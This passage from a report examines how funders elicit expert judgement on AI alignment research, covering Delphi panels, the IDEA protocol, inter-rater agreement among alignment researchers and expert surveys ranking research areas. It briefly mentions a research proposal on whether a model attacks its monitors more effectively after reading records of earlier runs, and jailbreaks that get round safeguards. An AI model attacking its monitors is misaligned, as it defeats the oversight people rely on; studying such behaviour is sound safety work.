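The upper bound works the same way. Suppose an expert thinks a retrained model will misbehave on 20% of test questions, with a range of 10% to 40%, and is 60% confident in that range. The rescaled range is about 7% to 47%. Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that experts are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level first, which is a reason to ask for one even though it is later replaced.

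During the discussion, the experts see a graph of everyone's first estimates, labelled with codenames. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value higher or lower. Some disagreements turn out to be about what the question means. The experts then make their second estimates privately, so they can keep their answers without a quarrel or change them without embarrassment. The facilitator averages these estimates, usually with equal weights. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is disputed, because large comparisons have found that averaging the experts' bounds does worse than fitting a probability distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions.

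In one of their examples, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16. After the discussion, only three experts changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Almost all of the improvement must have come from one person, because everyone else had already answered 0.50 or less.

### Five experts and one replication

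Suppose Rao and colleagues had published their first finding, that a realigned model resists further bad training, before noticing that their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. An organiser asks five imaginary experts how likely an independent team is to get the same result with the same model and newly written financial advice.

| Expert | First range | First best guess | Reason given in the discussion | Second best guess |
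|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60–90% | 80% | The effect was large and appeared in every run | 45% |
| B | 50–85% | 70% | Related papers report similar effects | 35% |
| C | 45–80% | 65% | Only one dataset supports the claim | 30% |
| D | 40–75% | 60% | The effect may not appear in other models | 50% |
| E | 5–30% | 15% | The safe answers are longer, so length may explain the effect | 20% |
| **Mean** | 40–72% | 58% | | 36% |
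| **Median** | | 65% | | 35% |

Only E had opened the data file. Once A, B and C hear about the answer lengths, they cut their estimates sharply. D had misread the question, which is about the same model. Correcting that raises D's estimate, but the point about length lowers it, and D ends up at 50%. E moves up slightly after A points out that a new team might copy the style of the original answers, including their length.

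When the real researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers, the resistance disappeared. If the new team's answers were also similar in length, the replication would probably fail. If it did fail, the squared error of the panel's mean estimate would have dropped from 0.34 before the discussion to 0.13 after it.

In the first round, the mean was better than the median because E knew something the others did not. The median would have been 65% whether E had said 1% or 55%. In the starfish example, the outlier was wrong, and the median would have been far better. One expert in five can shift the mean of their probabilities by at most 20 percentage points, but a wild guess can shift the mean of a count or a density by any amount. The mean is therefore a reasonable choice for estimating the probability that a result replicates, and after a good discussion it may hardly differ from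 the median.

### Evidence that exchange helps

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgements. Some compared Delphi panels with statistical groups, whose members' separate answers are pooled. The Delphi panels did better in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

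The evidence that Delphi beats plain averaging is fairly strong, because if it had no advantage, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time. The evidence that it beats an ordinary meeting is thin, because it would win at least five of six about 11% of the time even with no advantage. These counts don't measure how large the wins were. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, so an organiser probably need not worry much about which one to choose.

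*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments in which 14 groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers. Face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate more often than not, while anonymous feedback more often improved them.

A much larger experiment found that discussion helped. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, giving them 20 seconds to answer each one alone. The audience then split into groups of five, which discussed four of the questions for a minute each and agreed on answers. Afterward, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

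The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On the four questions that the groups did not discuss, answering a second time reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%. The improvement therefore seems to have come from the discussion and not just from answering twice.

A single group, however, did no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and two groups did no better than ten separate people. The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined three or more groups. Discussion had made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so the groups' errors could partly cancel out. A funder with 20 experts might therefore do better with four panels of five than with one panel of 20. The averaged private second answers were generally more accurate than the agreed ones, which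 supports not forcing a consensus, as in the IDEA protocol.

The audience differed from a panel of alignment researchers in ways that could explain the conflict with Dalkey's results. Its members were strangers with little reason to care who was right about the height of the Eiffel Tower, whereas alignment researchers may have built careers on the claim under discussion and may need a grant from another panelist.

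The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne used the IDEA protocol to estimate the probability that claims from social and behavioural science papers would replicate. Participants worked in small groups and assessed about 3,000 claims in 18 months. Another team ran prediction markets on the same body of claims.

In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) report that groups correctly classified 84% of 25 claims with known replication outcomes. Across all pairs of one claim that replicated and one that did not, the groups gave the replicated claim a higher probability 94% of the time.

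A later test was less encouraging. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) collected judgements on 100 claims and ran 29 new replications. Of the claims tested in replications, more experienced groups classified 61% correctly and beginners 69%. Beginners also changed their estimates more after the discussion. Both tests are small, but the second is probably the better guide to alignment because it also concerned new papers in a fast-moving field. This accuracy is better than a coin toss but would be a weak basis for rejecting a paper.

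### A panel of 272 experts on AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest recent Delphi study in AI. Its panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, including misalignment, cyberattacks and job losses. Experts rated a risk's severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people.

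Before the second and third rounds, participants saw histograms of the answers, an AI-generated summary of the comments, and the comments themselves, without names. In the final results, participants estimated an average 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continued. The study's definition of catastrophe includes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

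The main text doesn't report how far answers moved between rounds. Other researchers could calculate this from the team's published data, but the result would be hard to interpret. To save time, the survey automatically filled in each expert's earlier answers, so experts who left an answer unchanged may have reconsidered it and stood by it, or may have clicked through without reconsidering it.

The definition of consensus may also affect the findings. On the five-point scales for vulnerability and responsibility, at least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60% exactly on it (the supplement says 50%). The panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues take this to mean that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable,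 but the consensus rule may explain part of the pattern. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half of the panel chose 5, so these items were already close to meeting the second condition, which isn't necessarily true of items with a median of 3.

On severity, the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, and misalignment was one of the risks that divided them. Some warned that it could become catastrophic quickly, while others doubted that current AI systems have goals at all. Saeri and colleagues conclude that Delphi exposes such disagreements without resolving them.

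The panel ranked risks, not research, and the organisers did not ask which mitigations would work. A funder can learn from a high score for misalignment that the problem is serious, but some proposals to solve it may still be hopeless, and a less serious problem may have a cheap solution. The method could be used to compare research agendas if the organisers asked different questions, such as how much an agenda would reduce the risk if it succeeded.

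### Learning or conformity?

The main objection to Delphi is that panellists may converge because they want to fit in or assume that the majority must be right. Anonymity reduces this pressure, but Bolger and Wright warn in *Improving the Delphi process* that some of it remains, and that a panellist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise. In the extreme case, called a deference cascade, later panellists only copy earlier ones.

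The example of the five imaginary experts shows how hard it is to spot the problem from the answers. Suppose they see only the first median of 65% and the middle range of 60% to 70%, without any reasons. E, who alone had looked at the data, feels isolated and moves from 15% to 50%. Nobody else moves. The answers now run from 50% to 80%, the same 30-point spread as after the discussion, when they ran from 20% to 50%. By the usual measure of convergence, the two panels did equally well. But without the reasons, the mean has risen to 65%, further from the likely outcome.

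Following the majority can be reasonable, since four colleagues' estimates are evidence. If E respects those colleagues, moving towards 65% may well improve E's own answer. It still makes the panel's answer worse, because the facilitator was going to average the estimates anyway, so the average now counts the majority's view twice and loses most of what E knew.

To tell learning from conformity, an organiser could randomly assign experts to receive no feedback, only the median, or only the reasons. The group given no feedback shows how much people change their answers because they have had time to think. If the median alone changes answers as much as the reasons do, the reasons are probably adding little.

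A more direct test is to show one random half of the panel the true median and the other half a figure that is, say, 20 points higher. If the second half's answers end up 8 points above the first half's, those experts have adopted 40% of the false shift without being given any argument for it. The organiser would have to explain the trick afterwards and discard the affected answers, and some experts might refuse to join another panel.

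Neither test shows whether the changes improved accuracy. To find out, the organiser needs seed questions, such as whether an alignment finding held up in another team's unpublished replication. The panel is learning if the experts who were furthest from the truth move most, as the outlier did in the starfish example, and conforming if experts with good answers abandon them as readily as those with bad ones. Disagreement between separate panels does not show that the discussion failed, because in the experiment by Navajas and colleagues the groups moved further apart even as the crowd's accuracy improved.

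The choice of members also matters. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that changing one's mind after discussion is most likely to be appropriate when the group is mixed and protects minority opinion. A panel of five researchers from one alignment organisation would be a poor test of that organisation's agenda, however well the facilitator ran it. An outsider could question the assumptions the five share, but when the panel is judging an agenda rather than a replication, the organiser may never learn whether the objection improved or worsened the panel's answer.

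## Do alignment researchers agree on which proposals are good?

Alignment researchers mostly do not agree on which proposals are good, except about the ones they feel sure of. In 2026, Baig and colleagues asked ten alignment researchers to score short project proposals. Two researchers who read the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues were building TASTE, a test of AI models' judgement, and used a procedure much like a two-person IDEA protocol, so their data also show how discussion affects judgements within the field.

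### Ten raters, 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues needed realistic proposals that no rater had seen. They started from 93 project ideas that staff at Anthropic, AISI and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted each idea, then wrote 80 new proposals in answer to each question. Several rounds of mostly automatic filtering left three proposals for each of 45 questions.

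One question was how researchers could anticipate attacks on a monitoring system when nobody has designed tests for those attacks. One proposal was to check whether a model attacks its monitors more successfully after reading records of its earlier runs under the same monitors.

The raters came from MATS, a training fellowship in AI safety, and Constellation, a research centre. They had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them judged each set of three proposals, in three steps:

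1. Each rater scored the proposals alone, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals. On the main scale, 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 the level of a research fellow and 5 the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Raters also called their confidence in each set weak, medium or strong.
2. The four raters split into two pairs, and each pair spent 60 minutes discussing its disagreements about the 15 proposals.
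3. Each rater revised the scores and the confidence label. Partners did not have to agree.

Baig and colleagues then compared each rater's preferences with those of the two raters in the other pair, because partners who have just talked tend to agree more anyway.

### What discussion changed

The table gives the agreement between a rater and the members of the other pair, with the number of comparisons in brackets. It leaves out ties.

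| Rater's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| **All** | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which fell by four points, a change small enough to be chance. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for overall agreement would run from 48% to 58% before discussion and from 43% to 55% after it. For strong-confidence judgements, it would run from 47% to 71% before and from 56% to 80% after. The real intervals are wider because the same raters and proposals recur across comparisons. Confident raters probably did agree more often than chance after discussion, but the rise in their agreement from 59% to 68% could easily be luck.

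The raters may have learnt which of their opinions others would share. Before the discussion, agreement was 59% for strong-confidence judgements and 52% for the rest. Afterwards the gap was wider, at 68% and 44%. Someone who hears a good objection may keep the same preference but feel less sure of it, which would make the confidence label more informative without changing how often people agree overall. The 44% is probably below 50% by chance.

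To test whether simple averaging would do as well as discussion, Baig and colleagues took the preferences that raters held with strong confidence before the discussion, averaged each rater's scores with their partner's, and compared the result with the other pair. Agreement was 57% on 44 comparisons, slightly below the 59% without averaging and well below the 68% after discussion. They infer that discussion adds something the separate scores did not contain.

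That may be right, but an 11-point difference between samples of 44 and 58 is weak evidence. The two figures also cover different sets of judgements, because raters who talked could lower their confidence in contested cases, while averaging kept the original labels. A fairer test would use only the proposals that raters were sure about after talking, and check how well the average of the two partners' scores from before they talked matched the other pair.

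One rater also supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence comparisons. All seven raters who gave any strong-confidence preferences agreed with the other pair more often on those than on their solo preferences overall, but for the rater who supplied 30, the difference was small (62% compared with 59%).

To compare these results with those for journals, the 53% has to become a correlation. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores have a correlation of r will prefer the same proposal this often:

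agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

An agreement of 53% implies a correlation of about 0.09 between raters. The average correlation of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found among journal reviewers would imply 61% agreement. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel would need about 39 raters to reach a reliability of 0.8 if the correlation were 0.09. If agreement were 58%, the top of the interval, it would still need about 12.

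The proposals themselves account for some of the disagreement. One model wrote them all, the same filters selected them, and 72% of the scores were 2 or 3. Ranking three such proposals is harder than sorting a funder's applications, some of which are hopeless. But agreement was also around 50% in a side study that compared human-written proposals with AI-written ones. Raters in that study had no discussion or confidence labels, so it doesn't settle how much of the disagreement comes from the proposals.

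### How 53% became 77%

A test of AI models needs answers that experts would mostly endorse, so Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest preferences. They selected pairs of proposals where one rater was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. Among proposals written for the same question, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83% but left only 18 comparisons.

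To get more data, they also paired proposals from different questions. Often no rater in the other pair of raters had scored both proposals, so they drew each proposal's score from the raters who had not discussed it with the first rater. With the two-point gap, agreement on these proposal pairs rose from 64% to 79%, on 135 comparisons.

166 pairs passed, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them and three others appeared in more than 20 each. Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Seven of these produced ties, and agreement on the other 85 was 77%. Cutting different pairs to meet the limit would have given between 70% and 82%. A stricter check, which used only raters who had scored both proposals, gave 83% but was possible for only 50 of the 92 pairs.

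The 77% is a fair estimate of how often other researchers side with a colleague who feels sure and sees a large difference, but not of how often researchers agree about proposals in general. After discussion, the scores allowed 8,511 comparisons between proposals for different questions. Fewer than 2% of these comparisons met both conditions, and agreement across all of them was about 51%.

Even for the easy cases, 77% may be a little high. Baig and colleagues checked their filters on the same data that produced the final figure. They also set aside a second batch of 24 questions, judged by only four of the raters, because agreement there was much lower. Six raters supplied all 92 preferences that serve as correct answers, and one supplied 38 of them. The test leans towards the taste of people who feel sure more readily than others.

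For a funder, the filters are more useful for deciding which comparisons need the panel's time. If a rater is sure that one proposal is much better than another, a second rater will usually agree, so the panel can concentrate on the closer or less certain comparisons. The funder still has to decide those, whereas test designers can leave them out.

The best AI model that Baig and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the chosen preferences 60% of the time, and the worst matched them 41% of the time, no better than chance. The raters' 77% is not quite comparable, because they could talk to a colleague before finalizing their scores, while the models worked alone.

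### Why the raters disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had an AI model summarise and classify 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% |
| One rater did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% |
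| Unclear how far the proposal should answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreadings, confusing text, unfamiliar literature and uncertainty about the question account for 37% of disagreements. Discussion should clear up many of these, but the expected gain in overall agreement was small, and agreement did not rise. Raters disagreed in 47% of comparisons before discussion, and misreadings accounted for 17% of those disagreements, so correcting every misreading could have raised agreement by at most eight percentage points. A study of this size could easily miss a gain of four points.

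The two largest causes of disagreement are harder to remove. Raters differed on whether a technique would work on more capable models and on how future AI systems would behave. Later experiments may settle some of these questions, but usually after the funding decision.

Other disagreements were about what a project is for. In one discussion, both raters understood a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, leave detectable traces. One ranked it highest because she saw it as a simple and necessary first step. Her partner found it obvious and preferred a more novel idea, and they agreed to differ. A funder could prevent some of these disputes by saying how much novelty it wants. The raters in this study had to decide for themselves how much novelty should count.

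There is some indirect evidence of how raters weighed different qualities in a proposal. Baig and colleagues asked five AI models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The raters' preferences correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' judgments of novelty, but only at 0.07 to 0.23 with their judgments of importance. The correlation with tractability was negative, so raters tended to prefer the project that the models thought a small team was less likely to finish. This may be because raters were told not to worry much about whether a project fitted into four months, and the models' judgments are only opinions. Still, the pattern is slightly worrying if the aim is to find projects that will work.

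### Ten minutes per proposal

Raters had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, which is about six minutes of scoring and four of discussion per proposal. The proposals were under 300 words each, but a rater needs to know the earlier work to see whether a proposal adds anything. The study may therefore have measured first impressions, and researchers who had an afternoon for each proposal might agree more.

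The share of misreadings supports this objection. Baig and colleagues also concluded that raters in their side study, who read longer proposals, would have needed more time and a discussion. But real selection can be hasty too. In December 2025 the team entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for the Fellows Program without telling the selectors. One came last out of 74 and the other came 37th, and nobody noticed that a model had written them. Baig and colleagues think the 37th place was due partly to the quality of the proposal and partly to the limited time for review, which they put at up to 30 minutes.

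More time would probably reduce misreadings and let raters look up earlier papers. It is less clear why more time would lead two raters to agree if they expect different things of future AI systems. Researchers could test whether extra time increases agreement by giving half the raters ten minutes per proposal and the other half two hours, then comparing agreement within each half.

### Rating arguments instead of proposals

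People who disagree about a conclusion may still agree on which arguments about it are good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. It contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts that each defend a position in AI safety, decision theory, ethics, politics or a similar subject. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, and Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques. By August 2026 the collection had grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*).

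Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, of which the two most important are centrality and strength. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims the critique attacks were false. Strength is how thoroughly the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes.

Suppose someone writes that AI systems can remember everything and are therefore potentially dangerous, and a critic replies that perfect memory does not necessarily make a system dangerous. The reply may be correct, with a strength of 0.9, but its centrality is only 0.1 because the writer never claimed that the danger was certain. The reply therefore refutes 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of the position.

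To measure agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed the critiques for seven to eight hours, about nine minutes per critique, and revised their ratings. The organisers told them to change a rating only because of an argument, not just because others disagreed.

Before the discussion, the raters' scores differed from the group's eventual average by 0.08 to 0.13 on a measure that combines the scales. After it, they differed by 0.06 to 0.07. Most large disagreements came from reading a text differently or expecting more or less detail in a critique, and nearly all of them shrank to 0.3 or less.

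Three disagreements between raters remained large. One concerned a critique of a text that claimed poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compared a person born without legs with a person whose legs the government removed at birth, and argued that both are equally unfree to walk. Overall ratings of this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, because some raters found the example more compelling than others did. In another case, however, raters who held opposite views of a critique's conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

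The raters of critiques agreed far more closely than the raters of proposals did, but this may not be because arguments are easier to judge. The average overall score was only a little above 0.3, so the set includes many critiques that any careful reader would mark down. The raters also had a detailed rubric and shared a background in this kind of work. Cooper and colleagues then compared each rater with the average of a group that included that rater and had just spent hours in discussion. The scores would have converged even if people had merely given in to the others. Comparing the raters with a second group, as Baig and colleagues did, would have been a stricter test.

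Agreement between raters who had not yet talked to each other is more informative. The dataset's creators used it to estimate how closely a perfect judge's ratings would match the experts' average rating, which is noisy. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes AI benchmark results, reports their estimate as a correlation of about 0.85.

A funder could use the method for proposals and agendas by collecting the main objections to each and asking experts how central and how strong each objection is, rather than asking for an overall score. A supporter and a sceptic of reading models' written reasoning might then agree on how serious a piece of contrary evidence is. They would still need to weigh the objections against the agenda's promise, and their different expectations and values would matter again there.

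### Do the scores survive the experiment?

This evidence only concerns agreement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) point out in *TasteVal* that TASTE compares models with expert preferences rather than project results, so it cannot show whether the preferred projects would have gone better. Testing that would require carrying out the proposals, including those that reviewers disliked.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared reviewers' scores for 43 ideas about language models before and after the ideas were carried out. Researchers had written 19 of the ideas and an AI model had written 24. Expert reviewers had already scored the written ideas. The organisers then assigned each idea at random to a researcher who had chosen its general topic. These researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a four-page paper. Then 58 new reviewers,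 who did not know where the ideas came from, scored the papers. Because the assignment did not depend on the first scores, the study avoids the usual problem that only highly rated ideas get tried.

The table gives the average scores, out of 10, before and after execution, and the correlation between an idea's two scores.

| | Human ideas | Correlation | AI ideas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
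| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

When reviewers judged the written proposals, they rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones on all four scales. After the experiments, the AI ideas scored slightly lower than the human ones, though with so few projects this difference could be chance. The AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores did, and that difference is statistically significant on all four scales.

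The correlations matter more to a funder than the averages, because a panel can be right about the average quality of a batch of ideas and still be little help in choosing among them. Average scores for the human ideas barely changed on three of the four scales, but the scores of individual ideas rose or fell almost regardless of where they had started.

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 19 and 24 ideas. For the overall score, the human figure is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.6, and the AI figure with one from −0.5 to 0.3. Noisy reviewing would also make any foresight look weaker than it is. If both sets of average scores had a reliability of 0.6, even perfect foresight would produce a correlation of only 0.6. The results therefore make excellent foresight unlikely, but they are consistent with either modest foresight or none.

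Reviewers' comments suggest why the first scores predicted so poorly. When reviewers had only the proposals, they often assumed that a method would work, or said that their score depended on it. Once they had results, they noticed weak gains, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers who ran the projects changed about three details per idea, such as the dataset, but left the core methods alone. Six AI ideas lost a planned study with human participants because it would have cost too much. One of them had excited reviewers because it promised to involve native speakers of several languages, and a later reviewer criticised their absence. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main result.

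There are two reasons for caution in applying this to alignment. One is that the second scores are still reviewers' opinions, though better informed, and partly reflect how skilfully somebody ran the project. The other is that the ideas were narrow. They concerned ways of prompting language models that researchers could test within three months, and only six were about safety. Reviewers might do better with proposals whose success depends less on one uncertain result, or worse with proposals about systems that do not exist yet.

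For experimental proposals, a funder can at least copy Si and colleagues' design on a small scale. They paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so a typical project cost about $2,700, excluding computing costs. Even if alignment researchers charged several times as much, a hundred-hour pilot for each finalist would be cheap compared with a large grant for the wrong proposal.

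## What do surveys of experts say about research agendas?

A hundred-hour pilot can test a proposal, but an agenda is too large to pilot, so funders sometimes survey experts about which agendas look best. Respondents to the most detailed survey favoured testing and monitoring AI systems over theory. But only a handful of people rated each research area, and surveys that asked the question differently got different answers.

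### Fifty-three experts and 105 research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) set out to rank technical research on AI reliability and security, which includes much of alignment. They listed 105 research areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose papers exemplified an area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew and could skip any area within them. They made 546 assessments, an average of about ten per respondent and five per area.

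Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra targeted funding over two years would produce "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges.

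O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two means to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They dropped 29 areas with fewer than three raters on either question, including every area in fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability. These were the top five of the remaining 76:

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
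| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

They also published a top 15, supposedly limited to areas that averaged at least 4 on both questions. Two of the 15 averaged less than 4 on tractability, namely safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and the mechanisms and limits of language models' reasoning (3.50). Exactly 15 areas do meet the threshold, but the list omits two of them, pluralistic value alignment and an area on transparency and communication protocols.

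To measure agreement, O'Brien and colleagues averaged the variances of the two sets of ratings. A lower figure means closer agreement.

| Strongest agreement | Variance | Strongest disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 0.29 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.80 |
| Multi-agent security | 0.34 | Feature and circuit analysis | 2.56 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 0.44 | Data centre security | 2.21 |
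| Evaluation methods and metrics | 0.45 | Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 2.00 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 0.47 | Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 1.95 |

Twelve raters gave verifiable architectures, meaning AI systems built so that engineers can prove things about their behaviour, a mean importance of 3.92. Only two sets of ratings fit the published mean and variance: eight 5s, three 2s and a 1, or seven 5s, two 4s, a 2 and two 1s. In either case, most raters thought the area very important, a few thought it nearly useless, and nobody was neutral. A funder who saw only the mean would miss this disagreement, because 3.92 looks like mild approval.

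The agreement tables omit areas with fewer than five raters, including four of the top five areas. O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless cite "strong expert consensus" as a reason to fund tests of dangerous capabilities. Elsewhere they more cautiously tell readers to treat the results as directional.

### How far one rater can move the ranking

When one rater changes an answer, the mean moves by the size of the change divided by the number of raters. Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. The table shows what would have happened if one of them had answered differently.

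| Third rater's answer | Mean importance | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (actual) | 5.00 | 21.25 | 1st |
| 4 | 4.67 | 19.83 | 3rd |
| 3 | 4.33 | 18.42 | 6th |
| 2 | 4.00 | 17.00 | Joint 14th |
| 1 | 3.67 | 15.58 | 23rd |

Finding hidden abilities ranked sixth and had 16 raters. If one of them had rated its importance 3 instead of 5, its promise score would have fallen only from 18.59 to 18.06, but it would still have dropped two places because the scores are so close together.

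A rough margin of error leads to the same conclusion. Even if the four raters of hacking tests agreed as closely as the raters of agent monitoring did, with a variance of 0.47, the 95% margin on the promise score would be about four points either way. Only 4.25 points separate first place from 15th. The survey is reasonable evidence that testing and monitoring belong near the top, but it can't show which kind of test should come first.

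Multiplying the means also affects the order, because among areas with equal totals it ranks those with balanced scores higher. Access control, which covers who and what can reach a model, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, while uncertainty quantification scored 3.75 for both. Their totals are equal, but their products are 13.06 and 14.06, so access control ranks 44th and uncertainty quantification 35th. The effect is small at the top of the ranking, where numbering the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would leave the first 11 areas in the same order.

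A bigger problem is that the product does not measure what a grant would achieve. Experts rate importance as if the core challenges were solved, but they rate tractability only in terms of measurable progress. Ten million dollars might buy a much better test for deception without bringing anyone close to a model that doesn't deceive.

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, studied how many raters a ranking needs. They used scores that 91 experts had given to 205 ideas for research on newborn health, drew random samples of the experts, and compared each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's. Samples of 15 experts typically shared 12 ideas with the full group's list, and samples of 55 shared 15. Larger samples helped little. About two ideas would have matched by chance. Five raters per area is well below the smallest sample they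 tested.

### People rate the field they work in

Surveying only the specialists who work on a research area avoids uninformed answers, but it can inflate the area's rating, because people tend to work on what they already believe in and often leave an area when they lose faith in it. Suppose 20 experts know enough to rate area A. The five who work on it give it an average of 4.6 and the other 15 give it 3.0, so the full group's average is 3.4. In area B, the 12 who work on it give it an average of 4.2 and eight others give it 4.0, for an overall average of about 4.1. A survey limited to people who work on each area would rank A above B, even though the full groups rate B higher.

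The bias would matter less if everyone inflated their own field equally, but the results suggest that they don't. The three respondents who rated double descent, a topic in deep learning theory, gave it an average importance of only 2.00. They may well study it for reasons unrelated to severe harm. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for bias towards respondents' own work, because the survey was anonymous. Of the 53 respondents, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a sign of broad optimism, but one would expect the same result if respondents mostly rated their own fields.

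Self-selection also makes scores hard to compare across areas. If the people who rate hardware security are stricter than those who rate multi-agent systems, hardware security will score too low relative to multi-agent systems. Organisers could correct for this if all raters scored a few of the same areas.

According to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, reviewers of health rankings often object that other experts would have ranked the ideas differently. Yoshida and colleagues found some support for this. Experts in high-income countries and those in low- and middle-income countries shared only eight ideas in their top 20s. Some of the difference was probably due to chance, since two separate groups will agree less than a sample and the group it came from. But the experts in poorer countries also gave systematically higher scores. For effects on equity, their median score was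 72 out of 100, compared with 48 from experts in richer countries.

### Ten million dollars and two years

The wording of the tractability question favours work that a small team can finish quickly and show to others, such as a new test for dangerous abilities, which produces a measurement. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when it has reason not to, is a poor fit. Respondents ranked it joint 19th for importance (access control was joint third), but its tractability score of 3.25 left it 39th for promise.

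Scores on the importance question can also hide large differences in the scale of harm. An area that might prevent an accident with 200 deaths and an area that might prevent human extinction can both score 5, because both would reduce severe harm. A funder who cares mainly about extinction can't tell the two apart by their scores.

The framing doesn't fully explain theory's low ranking. Double descent scored slightly higher on tractability than eliciting latent knowledge, but ranked 74th because its raters thought it unimportant. O'Brien and colleagues chose the budget and period to help with near-term funding decisions, and they list important but less tractable areas separately, so their ranking is best read as advice on how to spend the next $10 million.

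### A newer ranking and a steeper scale

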